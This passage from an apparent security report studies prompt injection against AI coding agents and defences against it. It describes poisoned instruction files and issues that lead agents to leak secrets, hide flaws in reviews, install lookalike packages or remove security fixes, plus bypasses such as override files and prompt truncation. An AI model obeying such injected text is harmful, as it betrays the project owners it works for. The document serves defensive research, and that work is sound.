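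| GPT-4o mini | File and description | File and description |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | Neither | Neither |

Seven models obeyed the instruction files, which gives 14 comparisons. In ten of them only the file worked, and in the other four both the file and the description worked. This count excludes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which resisted both routes. With them included, only the file worked in ten of 18 cases, and the description never worked alone.

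In one vendor's setup, Google's, the researchers changed the event that starts the workflow so that outsiders' pull requests could trigger it with access to the project's secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning. The theft of the Gemini key depends on this change.

Five runs are too few to establish that a model is safe. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing five times in a row. The results did hold up on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the researchers reworded the attacks, with all ten paraphrases of each attack working from the file and failing from the description.

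The two resistant models were the newest tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that training can help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini in the test, obeyed both files. Nakibly and Babo's replay used newer models but tested hidden text in issues and pull requests, so it doesn't show whether those models would resist an instruction file.

Isbarov and colleagues found the same problem when they built similar Claude Code workflows for GitLab, another site for hosting software projects, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each site when placed in instruction files. When placed in descriptions, they never succeeded on GitLab or GitHub, but on Hugging Face the agent revealed a credential in all five runs and hid the flaw in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a description the same standing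 as the project's orders, but they didn't confirm this. They wrote both workflows themselves, so these results don't apply to GitLab's own AI product.

### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and used five ordinary review tasks to measure how much useful work each defence prevented. In one of the attacks, an outsider runs up the project's bill by submitting a very long description and getting the agent to write a very long answer. This cost the owner $1.11 per pull request, or $0.32 if the model refused.

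| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Successful attacks (of 9) | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| Don't leave the access token on disk | 5 | 6 | Hiding the flaw; stealing the Gemini key; running up the bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 | Hiding the flaw; running up the bill |
| Delete Markdown files from the downloaded copy | 4 | 3 | Both attacks through the description; running up the bill |
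| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 | Nothing in this set |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | Everything, though the agent couldn't merge the change |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 | 2 | Hiding the flaw through the description; running up the bill |
| The same three plus the author filter | 3 | 0 | Nothing in this set |

Keeping the token off the disk is a one-line change that had no measured downside in these tests, so every project should make it. It doesn't protect other secrets or the agent's judgement.

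The author filter stopped all nine attacks and blocked only one of the five ordinary tasks. All nine attacks came from outsiders, though, so a filter that keeps the agent from running for outsiders was bound to stop them. It would not stop a malicious instruction file that someone had already merged, because the agent would load that file even when reviewing a trusted member's change. The filter could also block much more ordinary work in a project that gets most of its pull requests from outsiders, since none of those pull requests would receive an automatic review.

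Deleting Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used instruction files, but it hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer. It also wouldn't remove instructions in other kinds of file, such as the TOML files from which Gemini CLI loads custom commands. The researchers didn't test attacks through TOML files.

A project can also require a maintainer to approve each outside run before the agent starts. This stops the attacks only if the maintainer notices something wrong and refuses, because the agent still loads the contributor's file after approval.

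### Loading orders from a reviewed version

A better rule is to load instruction files only from a version of the project that its maintainers have reviewed, usually the branch that the pull request would change. The agent can still read the contributor's version of these files as a proposed edit, without obeying it. Isbarov and colleagues didn't measure this rule separately, but it should stop the same six attacks that deleting Markdown files does, and it leaves the documentation in place. The main drawback is that contributors can't use the automatic review to try out new instructions before a maintainer merges them.

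Anthropic has partly adopted this approach. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* describes a flaw in Claude Code Action, which started in the contributor's copy of the project and enabled every tool server listed in its `.mcp.json` file. An attacker could use a malicious file to run code and steal the workflow's secrets. A model that resists injected instructions wouldn't have prevented this, because the harness acted on the file. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* traces the problem to downloading the contributor's branch, which gives the attacker control of the agent's working folder.

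Since version 1.0.74, Claude Code Action has replaced `.mcp.json` and the `.claude/` folder with the target branch's copies before Claude Code starts. Projects should check that their version does the same for CLAUDE.md files, including those in subfolders, because Claude Code also follows instructions in them. Anthropic's lower-level component, claude-code-base-action, does not restore any of these files, according to the *Security* guide for Claude Code Action.

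For workflows that run with the project's secrets, the guide recommends putting the reviewed version in the main folder and the contributor's files in a subfolder, which the workflow then gives Claude Code as an additional directory. By default, Claude Code doesn't load CLAUDE.md files from additional directories, but it does load them from subfolders of the main folder when the agent reads files there. Both rules cover this subfolder, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain which one applies. Either way, a project can exclude the contributor's instruction files with the `claudeMdExcludes` setting, then check Claude Code's log of the files it loaded.

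### Reviewing changes to the orders

The reviewed version may still be unsafe if the review was careless. Karliner recommends examining instruction files as carefully as executable code. A project can also name the people who must approve any change to these files. On GitHub, it can list those people in a file called CODEOWNERS and require their approval before a merge.

The list of protected files has to be complete. If a folder contains both AGENTS.md and AGENTS.override.md, Codex reads only AGENTS.override.md, so an attacker could add that file without touching the protected AGENTS.md. Users can also configure Codex to accept other names, such as TEAM_GUIDE.md. For Claude Code, the list should include every file that a CLAUDE.md imports. CODEOWNERS needs the same protection, or someone could first change who has to approve edits to the protected files.

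Reviewers also need to see the instructions as the agent will receive them. GitHub's warning helps with invisible Unicode. Claude Code removes most HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the model receives it, but keeps those inside code blocks, which people can see on GitHub. If the agent later opens the file with its reading tool, it receives the hidden comments too.

Even if a file is fully visible, the model may receive different text, because the harness combines several files. Vaughan, in *Advanced AGENTS.md Patterns for Monorepos* (2026), notes that Codex cuts off the combined text without warning at its size limit. Codex adds the top folder's file first, so someone could lengthen the main AGENTS.md until a security rule in a subfolder's file no longer fits. A reviewer looking at either file alone might not notice. The safest display would show the complete combined text, the source of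 each part, and anything the harness left out.

### Folder trust prompts

On a developer's own machine, several harnesses ask whether to trust a project's folder before an agent works in it. Anthropic says Claude Code shows this prompt when someone starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted. Claude Code also asks before a project's CLAUDE.md imports files from outside the working folder. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes flaws that let a malicious project run code before the developer answered the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed these flaws in version 2.0.71.

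Gemini CLI still works in an untrusted folder, but with fewer features. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, it ignores the project's settings, doesn't connect to tool servers or load custom commands, and asks before using any tool. It also doesn't load instruction files from other folders named in the local settings, though Google's list of restrictions doesn't mention a GEMINI.md in the untrusted folder itself. Vaughan reports that Codex loads a project's configuration file only if the user trusts the project. OpenAI's instructions for AGENTS.md don't include that condition.

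A developer answers these prompts for a folder, but the files in it can change. Claude Code saves the answer for each folder, so a maintainer who trusts their own project and then switches to a stranger's branch would apparently get no new prompt, even if the branch contains a new CLAUDE.md. A harness could avoid this by asking again whenever an instruction file differs from the version the developer accepted.

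Anthropic notes that Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively with the `-p` option. With no user present, an unattended workflow therefore has to choose a reviewed version itself.

Claude Code limits what an instruction file can authorise. Anthropic explains that the harness enforces permission rules and that nothing in CLAUDE.md can change what they allow, so instructions in a poisoned file can't authorise a forbidden action. This limit doesn't protect a review, because an agent needs no extra permission to leave a flaw out of its report.

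## Keeping a trust label when an agent rewrites text

Coding agents summarise issues, answer comments, keep notes and open pull requests, and other agents read what they write. If a harness labels each new text by the account that posted it, a stranger's words can gain trust when an agent restates them.

### The least trusted input sets the label

*Label propagation* is the rule that text derived from other text inherits its trust label. A text with several sources takes the lowest label among them:

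label of the output = min(labels of everything the model had read)

An agent that has read both a member's comment (`approved`) and a stranger's issue (`none`) can therefore only write text labelled `none`. The rule applies to everything in the prompt, including an issue the agent fetched thirty steps earlier, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a model's answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the influence of different inputs as an open research problem.

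A label can also list everyone who could have written a text, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes. If Ana or Ben could have written one document and Ben or Chloe could have written another, the label on a summary of both lists all three people. This keeps more information than a trust level does, because it shows whose words may be in the summary.

Propagating labels protects a project only if something checks them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the full method as labelling the data, propagating the labels, and checking them before each tool call. The check can allow the call, block it or ask a person.

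### Copying and influence

Untrusted text can change an agent's action without appearing in it. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this implicit influence and distinguish it from explicit propagation, where the content appears in the action, possibly paraphrased. They test for influence by replacing the untrusted text with something neutral and asking whether the agent would still have acted the same way.

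Suppose a stranger claims in an issue that a package is abandoned and recommends another. If the agent installs the recommended package, the package's name appears in the code, and a reviewer can trace it to the issue. If the stranger instead claims that a security test is unreliable, the agent may delete the test. That change contains none of the stranger's words, so a search for copied text would find nothing.

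The minimum rule covers both cases because it applies whether or not the stranger's text had any effect. It therefore also lowers the label of much text that the stranger didn't influence.

Both kinds of propagation can also happen across sessions through an agent's notes, so the harness has to store a label with each note.

### A stranger's issue becomes merged code

Suppose Priya, who isn't associated with a project, reports that its app can't connect on her company's network. She adds that switching off a certificate check fixes the problem. The check confirms that the app is connected to the right server, so switching it off is dangerous. The project has a triage agent with a floor of `none` and a coding agent with a floor of `approved`. The triage agent summarises new reports in a daily issue.

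| Step | Level under GitHub's published rules | Level with propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Priya opens her issue | `none` | `none` |
| The triage agent posts a summary that repeats her suggestion | `approved`, because a recognised bot posted it | `none` |
| The coding agent reads the summary and opens a pull request | `approved`, because the branch belongs to the project | `none`, if the agent may read the summary at all |
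| A maintainer reviews and merges the change | `merged` | `merged` for the reviewed change; the summary stays at `none` |

Without propagation, Priya's suggestion gains trust at the second step, although nobody decided that it was safe. The maintainer does make a decision at the last step, but the change appears to come from the project's own agents. If the label had propagated, the coding agent's floor would have kept out the summary, and the last two steps would have happened only if somebody had endorsed it.

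GitHub's documentation supports the second row. The manual puts "trusted platform bots" at `approved`, and the repository maintenance guide names Dependabot and github-actions as examples. Comments and issues that a workflow posts with its built-in token appear under the github-actions account. GitHub Next adds that the built-in list includes Copilot and that projects can add other bots. None of these documents makes an exception for text that a bot wrote after reading a stranger's post.

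The guide recommends a similar arrangement. A triage workflow may post comments, while workflows that change code have a floor of `approved` or `merged`. The triage workflow's floor of `unapproved` would keep out Priya's issue but let in a contributor's, and the resulting comment would pass the coding agent's floor.

In theory, the write rule described earlier prevents this, because an agent that accepts text at `none` may not write to a place that requires `approved`. But GitHub's README for the gateway describes the check on outgoing posts only in terms of secrecy.

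Correcting the bot's label would not be enough either. The pull request would still start at `approved` because of its branch, even if the summary stayed at `none`.

A project can imitate propagation with GitHub's existing settings. If the triage workflow adds a refusal label to every summary issue, the summary falls to `none` whoever posted it. A maintainer can remove the label after checking the summary. The workflow should add the label in a fixed step rather than rely on the model, because a stranger might persuade the model to leave it out.

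GitHub also has most of the information it needs to do this automatically. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), posts by agents carry a record of the workflow and run that created them. A gateway could look up that run's floor and give the post the same level.

### Agent notes that keep their level

GitHub already does something similar with agents' saved notes. The specification defines cache poisoning as a lower-integrity agent writing data that a higher-integrity run later uses without checking its provenance. To prevent it, GitHub's *Cache Memory* describes a separate branch of the notes for each integrity level in workflows that set a floor:

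| Floor of the current run | Notes it can read |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Those from `merged` runs |
| `approved` | Those from `approved` and `merged` runs |
| `unapproved` | Those from all but `none` runs |
| `none` | All notes |

Before a run starts, the harness combines the branch for that run's level with the branches for higher levels, keeping the higher level's version wherever they conflict. After the run, it saves the agent's changes only to the run's own branch. If Priya's suggestion got into the triage agent's notes, the coding agent couldn't load those notes.

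The harness takes the label from the run's floor, so it doesn't need to track what the agent read. A triage run that read only members' comments would still save its notes at `none`. That label is lower than the comments justify, but no note can get a higher level than the run that wrote it.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

A stricter way to control influence is to have the agent decide what to do before it reads anything untrusted. Wang and colleagues group two such information-flow defences together, FIDES and CaMeL. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works roughly like this:

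1. A *planner*, the model that decides which tools to use, reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An interpreter (a program that carries out other programs) runs it step by step.
3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, a second model without tools reads the text and returns a value, such as a date.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

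Untrusted text can supply values and determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. For instance, if the user asks the agent to copy three issue titles into a report, a malicious title could spoil the report but couldn't make the agent open the project's secrets.

This only works if the task can be planned in advance, though. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* calls a task *data-independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response work whatever the data contains. Copying the titles can be data-independent, but fixing a failing test can't be, because the agent has to see the failure before it knows which file to open.

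### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

FIDES, the system from that paper, lets the planner keep making decisions as it works but hides untrusted text from it. When a tool returns text that is less trusted than the conversation so far, the harness stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a *quarantined model*, which has no tools, answer a question about the contents. If the planner itself opens the variable, the whole conversation's trust label drops, and the policy may then block later tool calls.

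FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold an injected instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on the answer. An attacker can still influence the answer. If the question is whether an issue describes a security hole, Priya's text could produce the wrong answer, and the label would not show whether this had happened.

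The FIDES paper tests several designs on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking. The "hide everything" agent never sees what its tools return, so it is the closest of these designs to an agent that follows a plan fixed in advance.

| AgentDojo tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | Hide everything, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
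|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75% | 37% | 48% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 44% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 56% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 35% | 48% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the basic agent without policy checks, and none against any design with them. Hiding everything stopped all the attacks even with the checks off. Without checks, FIDES let through 21 attacks because its planner could still open a variable and follow instructions in it.

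The 8% advantage for FIDES mentioned earlier is over a basic agent with the same checks. Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks and the basic agent with checks about 42%, but the unprotected agent completed about 84%. Part of that drop occurred because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the policy would still block some tasks by design. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file lowers the conversation's label, and the policy then blocks the payment.

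### NeuroTaint: auditing afterwards

NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' system, lets the agent work normally and then examines the log:

1. It records where untrusted text entered, and stores that record with anything the agent saves to memory.
2. For each sensitive action, such as sending a message or running code, it finds the untrusted texts that could have reached the action.
3. It looks for their content in the action, starting with exact matches and moving on to similar meaning.
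4. If it finds none, another model judges whether the agent would have acted the same way without the untrusted text.

The fourth step looks for the kind of influence that led to the deleted test. It relies on the judgment of a model that also reads the untrusted text, so an attacker might be able to mislead the model.

Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on TaintBench, a benchmark they built from 400 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text is supposed to reach a sensitive action. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these cases and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, was 0.928 out of 1, against 0.522 for FIDES.

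The gap probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. FIDES blocks actions based on labels and doesn't try to detect whether text really had an effect, so the test counts its cautious blocks as errors. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks by other researchers that measure whether an action was unsafe, not which text caused it.

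Most of the TaintBench results come from agents running GPT-4.1 mini. When the agents ran Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the labelled cases. Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to stronger models refusing before the sensitive action, so some of the counted misses may have contained nothing to find.

An audit after the fact can't recover a stolen secret. It could still be useful when a coding agent's only output is a pull request, because the project could run it before anyone merges the change.

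### Label creep in coding

*Label creep* is the gradual loss of trust when every output takes the lowest label among its inputs. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless there are safe rules for relaxing labels.

Coding is a hard case because the agent learns what to do by reading. To fix a failing test, it runs the test, reads the error message, opens the file named in the message, and perhaps looks up a dependency's documentation. Any of these can contain an outsider's words. Even an error message may quote text from a contributor's branch or a downloaded package. Once the agent has read any such text, everything it writes afterward counts as untrusted, including a correct one-line fix.

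Hiding untrusted text from the agent helps less in coding than in office work, because an agent can forward an email without reading it but can't fix code it hasn't seen. A quarantined model could read the code and write the patch, but the patch would still be untrusted, and running the tests would execute it.

The FIDES paper classifies only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as requiring the agent to choose its steps based on what it reads, compared with 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. The banking and Slack tasks are therefore a better guide to coding, and FIDES completed about half of them. This evidence is still only a rough guide, because AgentDojo has no coding tasks and TaintBench uses general agent frameworks rather than coding agents such as Codex or Claude Code. How much label propagation hinders agents in real repositories is still largely unmeasured.

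How quickly labels creep also depends on the labels that text starts with. Microsoft and GitHub have added labels to GitHub's MCP server that mark every file and issue from a public repository as untrusted. An experimental version of GitHub's Copilot CLI keeps one label for the whole conversation, so on a public project the conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the agent fetches a file through the server. Under Microsoft's example policy, the agent can still post publicly unless it has read both untrusted text and private data. The policy could stop a leak from a private repository, but an agent that reads only public text could still follow Priya's suggestion.

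A harness can slow label creep by starting a new conversation for each task, so that a stranger's issue read during one task doesn't lower the label of later, unrelated work. The FIDES paper also mentions a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. If the stranger's issue isn't among them, the new answer can keep a higher label, because the model produced it without reading the issue.

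### Labels that the model can see

All of these designs enforce labels outside the model. A harness could also write the label into the prompt, for instance by introducing Priya's issue as text from an untrusted stranger. There is little direct evidence on whether this changes a model's behaviour. A good test would give a model the same text several times and vary only the label.

The closest evidence is mixed. Isbarov and colleagues found that several models obeyed an instruction in a project's instruction file but ignored it in a pull request's description, so the way a harness presents a text clearly matters. But the files and descriptions differed in more than trust, and the experiment didn't use explicit labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that persistent attackers have consistently got around markers that separate instructions from data, which suggests that a visible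 trust label would also fail against a determined attacker.

Labels might be more useful for planning. In one FIDES test, the planner fetched a list of Slack channels that it didn't need, which lowered the conversation's label. A planner given the labels and the policy might avoid such steps, and Microsoft lists this as future work.

The harness should enforce its own copy of the label, regardless of what the model sees. Otherwise Priya could make her issue look trusted by writing "approved by the maintainers" at the top. Microsoft's prototypes send labels in a metadata field separate from the text.

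### When a person may raise a label

Label propagation needs a legitimate way to raise labels, because otherwise no agent could ever act on a stranger's bug report. A person can raise the label of a derived text after judging the text fit for the use that the higher label allows. This endorsement should cover only that text and leave the labels of its sources unchanged.

| Text | What the reviewer must have seen |
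|---|---|
| Summary of a stranger's issue | The raw text of both the summary and the issue |
| An agent's pull request | Every changed line, including comments and documentation, and the issue that led to the change |
| A note in an agent's memory | The whole note, and which texts the agent had read when it wrote it |

The reviewer needs the sources because a derived text can look reasonable on its own. A maintainer who sees only the triage agent's summary might mistake the advice about the certificate check for the agent's own diagnosis. If the maintainer could also see Priya's issue, they would know that the advice came from a stranger and that nobody had tested it.

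An agent's explanation of its own work can't replace this review. If the agent read untrusted text, its description of the pull request has the same low trust label as the code. *SafeFlow* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, lets a model's explanation point to evidence but not clear a label, which stays until an explicit release condition is met.

People also approve a harness's requests carelessly, and Microsoft argues that frequent requests wear down their attention. It suggests asking only when a policy requires it and showing users where the untrusted data came from. For coding agents, the review before a merge is a sensible place to ask, since maintainers already read the code then.

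A maintainer can also read Priya's issue and write the task for the coding agent in their own words. Priya has still influenced the task, but a person has decided which parts of her report the agent should act on, and the agent never receives her text.

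## Screening texts for attacks

Few projects have enough maintainers to read the raw text of every issue before an agent does, so a screening program can do part of that work. A screener can catch an attack from a trusted account, which a trust label can't. But it will also miss some attacks and flag some harmless posts. Because attacks are rare, even a very accurate screener can raise mostly false alarms.

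### A screening pipeline in order

A sensible pipeline runs cheap, fixed checks first and saves models and people for what remains:

1. The harness fetches a post's raw text, renders it as GitHub would, and compares the two versions. Any text missing from the rendered version is hidden.
2. The harness removes the hidden text or flags it. It can exempt exact template text and markers from the project's trusted accounts.
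3. A small, cheap model classifies everything that is left, including the visible text, as harmless, doubtful or an attack.
4. A stronger model or a person examines the doubtful posts with more context, such as the author's history.
5. The harness blocks the post, holds it for a maintainer, or passes it to the agent.

The comparison in the first step needs no language model. Nakibly and Babo used a simpler detector that only extracts HTML comments, and it checked about 4,300 items a second on a single laptop-class machine. That detector would have been enough to expose the passage in issue #28575.

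Holding a post is usually better than blocking it, because a genuine bug report held by mistake is delayed rather than lost. The harness should also hold a post if the classifier gives no verdict. In the replay of the 43 attacks, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer about half the time, so a screener built on a similar model might give no verdict on many attacks. The same pipeline must also screen pages and files that the agent fetches while it works. Each verdict applies only to the version that the screener read.

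### Protecting the classifier from the text it reads

The classifier is also a language model, so an attacker can write text aimed at it. A hidden note claiming that an issue has already passed review could mislead the classifier as easily as a triage agent.

Nakibly and Babo put each hidden passage between delimiters, which are strings that mark where data begins and ends. They deleted any copies of the delimiters inside the passage so that an attacker couldn't fake the end of the data, and they told the model never to follow instructions in the passage. They put facts that the poster couldn't forge, such as whether the poster owned the repository, outside the delimiters.

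Delimiters are weak protection against a determined attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested Spotlighting, which uses delimiters to show an agent which text to trust, and more than 95% of the attacks succeeded. A classifier trained on attacks aimed at it seems to work better. In *WARD* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, existing classifiers missed many more attacks when the malicious pages also contained text aimed at the classifier, but one trained on such text still caught nearly all of them.

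It is safer to assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the classifier, and to limit the consequences. The classifier can run without tools, and the harness can reject any output from it except a few fixed verdicts. With both limits in place, an attacker who fools the classifier can only cause a wrong verdict.

Forcing a model to answer in a rigid format may make it worse at detecting attacks, though. In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) screened 51 malicious bug reports with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model caught 24 when answering in plain text and 18 when filling in a structured form. In the plain-text version, they asked for the verdict on the first line and an explanation below it. A harness can check that the first line contains an allowed verdict and keep the explanation away from the agent.

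### Keywords and classifiers in the GitHub census

Searching for suspicious phrases is the simplest kind of screening, but it worked badly on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo compiled 3,721 phrases typical of injected instructions and searched one month of issues, pull requests and comments. After they excluded text by repository owners and AI review tools, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29, far more than the seven actual attempts, were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of filters.

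Starting from hidden text worked better, but the language models still made many mistakes. The small model had instructions to flag a post when unsure, and it passed 34,448 items to the stronger model. Among the items left after the template check, the stronger model had called 1,019 attacks:

| What reviewers decided about the 1,019 | Items |
|---|---|
| Attack | 32 |
| A project's marker for its own agents | 101 |
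| A setting for an AI reviewer, or other text steering what an agent writes | 48 |
| A notice that restricts agents | 8 |
| None of these, such as a note to people or an owner's test | 830 |

Only 3% of the model's attack verdicts were correct. The model also missed 11 of the 43 confirmed attacks, labelling them as merely steering what an agent writes. People found these 11 only because they reviewed all 2,462 items with that label. A project that blocked only the items the model labelled as attacks would have let through about a quarter of the confirmed attacks.

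A project's own screener should do somewhat better than this. The models in the census received the title and the hidden text but not the visible post, and they had to judge unfamiliar repositories. A project can give its screener the whole post and a list of the markers its agents use.

### Why most alarms are false

The low share of correct alarms follows largely from how rare attacks are, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Two products give the number of alarms to expect:

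true alarms = attacks × detection rate

false alarms = harmless posts × false-alarm rate

Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. On the census's 142.7 million items, it would catch about 39 of the 43 attacks and raise about 142,700 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 3,700 would be real, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of items correctly.

Narrowing the set of posts first changes the result. The table applies the same detector to smaller sets:

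| Posts that the detector reads | Number of posts | True alarms | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the census | 142.7 million | 39 | 142,700 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Posts with hidden text | 4.9 million | 39 | 4,900 | 1 in 130 |
| Posts with hidden text by non-owners, if they wrote half of them | 2.45 million | 27 | 2,450 | 1 in 90 |
| New issues and pull requests in Gemini CLI, March 7 to August 19 | 7,300 | 4 | 7 | 1 in 3 |

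The hidden-text filter removes 97% of the posts and none of the 43 attacks, because the census counted only hidden attacks. Screening only posts by non-owners helps less. Non-owners posted 30 of the 43 attacks, or 70%, so this raises the share of alarms that are real only if non-owners wrote less than 70% of the harmless posts. The table's figure of one half for that share is an assumption.

The last row shows that the problem is much milder for a project that attackers target. Checking seven false alarms in five months takes Gemini CLI's maintainers very little work. At the average attack rate, a project with 1,000 posts a year would get one false alarm a year and a real alarm about every 3,700 years. Its maintainers could check each alarm, but after a few years of false alarms they might stop looking carefully.

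The 43 attacks the census found are a lower bound, because it left out visible attacks and its models may have missed some hidden ones. Even if there were ten times as many attacks among the 142.7 million items, only one alarm in 370 would be real. If many of the missing attacks are visible, a screener that looks only at hidden text would miss them.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% is not pessimistic, although the census's stronger model did better. It wrongly labeled as attacks about 0.02% of the items with hidden text, not counting template text. On *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks in web pages, the detector BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40% of harmless pages, depending on which view of the page it read. Even a 1.35% rate would have meant about 100 false alarms in Gemini CLI's tracker.

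### Stripping hidden text

A harness can delete all hidden text instead of checking it for attacks. When Nakibly and Babo repeated their replay with the HTML comments removed, none of the five models carried out any of the 43 attacks. The models also did more of their ordinary work. Opus returned no answer in 6 runs, down from 22, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 4, down from 16.

The cost is that projects lose their own markers, along with the 345 notices that restrict agents and the 374 texts that steer what an agent writes, many of them settings for a team's AI reviewer. The alternative is to strip only what outsiders hide, and the census's data on authors make it possible to compare three versions of the rule:

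| Whose hidden text the harness strips | Attacks removed (of 43) | Markers removed (of 1,519) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 43 | 1,519 |
| That of accounts with no association | 29 | 3 |
| That of contributors too | 29 | 302 |

The last two rows leave out accounts that no longer exist, which posted one of the outsiders' attacks and up to 29 of the markers. Stripping contributors' text removes no further attacks and destroys the project leads' 299 markers. A list of trusted accounts would keep those markers and still strip text posted by an attacker who had become a contributor.

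The remaining 13 attacks came from repository owners, and most were the bait issues. A visiting agent's harness should therefore strip all hidden text, including the owners'. The project's own agents can keep hidden text written by insiders.

Removing HTML comments does not stop attackers who use other markup, as Trail of Bits did against Copilot. Comparing the raw text with the rendered page catches more methods than a list of forbidden constructs does. Nakibly and Babo decoded 1,797 stretches of invisible Unicode in READMEs, and almost all were legitimate parts of emoji, flags, or Persian and Arabic spelling. Deleting every invisible character would misspell Persian words, so a screener would do better to decode long runs and leave isolated characters alone.

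### A security report that quotes an attack

Suppose a researcher reports a prompt injection flaw in a project's triage agent and includes the malicious text in a code block so the maintainers can reproduce it. The report is honest and urgent, but it also contains an instruction that works on the agent, and the code block doesn't keep the agent from reading it.

A classifier that judges only the author's intention would pass an honest report that quotes an attack. An attacker could exploit this by presenting a real attack as a quotation. A classifier that flags any malicious instruction would delay every honest report of this kind, including ones about flaws that attackers are already using.

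When a security report quotes an attack, the harness should hold the report and notify a maintainer at once, since such reports need a person anyway. If an agent has to label the report first, the harness can replace the quoted attack with a note that it has removed a passage. The agent can still tell from the rest of the report that it concerns security.

### Harmful requests in plain words

Screening is harder when an attack looks like an ordinary request. An attacker may use a bug report to ask an agent to add a package, relax a check or undo a recent change, but genuine reports contain the same requests.

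*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested malicious GitHub issues on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. The researchers turned six genuine issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious variants and ran each with six combinations of agent and model. The malicious issues got past every safeguard in 66.5% of runs, or 2,776 of 4,176 according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*. Six original issues are too few to represent GitHub as a whole. The models were GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer ones might do better.

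According to Vaughan's summary of *IssueTrojanBench*, the most ordinary request was the most successful. Issues that asked the agent to install an invented package with a name like that of a real library succeeded 96.6% of the time, compared with 24.9% for issues that asked for a script to exhaust the computer's resources. Sonnet 4.6 refused every request for such a script but complied with 83.3% of the requests to install a package. Instructions in the issues' text and similar documents worked about 72% of the time whether they were hidden or visible, so stripping hidden text wouldn't have stopped the visible ones. All the refusals came from the models, and the harnesses' safeguards didn't stop any of the attacks.

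The benchmark tests agents, not screeners. Przymus and colleagues tested both, using SWE-agent, a coding agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They generated 51 bug reports in the style of a hurried, annoyed developer. One, for example, complained that a security fix in the web framework Django rejected legitimate pages and asked for its removal. The agent wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted. The researchers also gave the reports to several screeners:

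| Screener | Reports flagged (of 51) |
|---|---|
| o4-mini with a custom prompt | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a custom prompt | 12 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 5 |
| PromptGuard, two versions (Meta) | 3 |
| LlamaGuard, two versions (Meta) | 0 |
| All of these together, including the structured versions of the prompts | 32 |

PromptGuard looks for text that tries to take over a model, and LlamaGuard looks for harmful intent. A request to undo a patch doesn't obviously contain either. Even o4-mini, which was given the context that an automated repair system would act on the report, caught only 6 of the 14 reports that asked to remove a security fix. It caught 8 of the 10 that would make the project's tests leak secrets.

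Przymus and colleagues argue that costs favour the attacker, because writing a malicious report cost about $0.0003 and screening one about $0.0027. But running the agent on a report cost $0.87, so screening adds only about 0.3% to that. The low detection rate of screening is a much bigger problem than its price.

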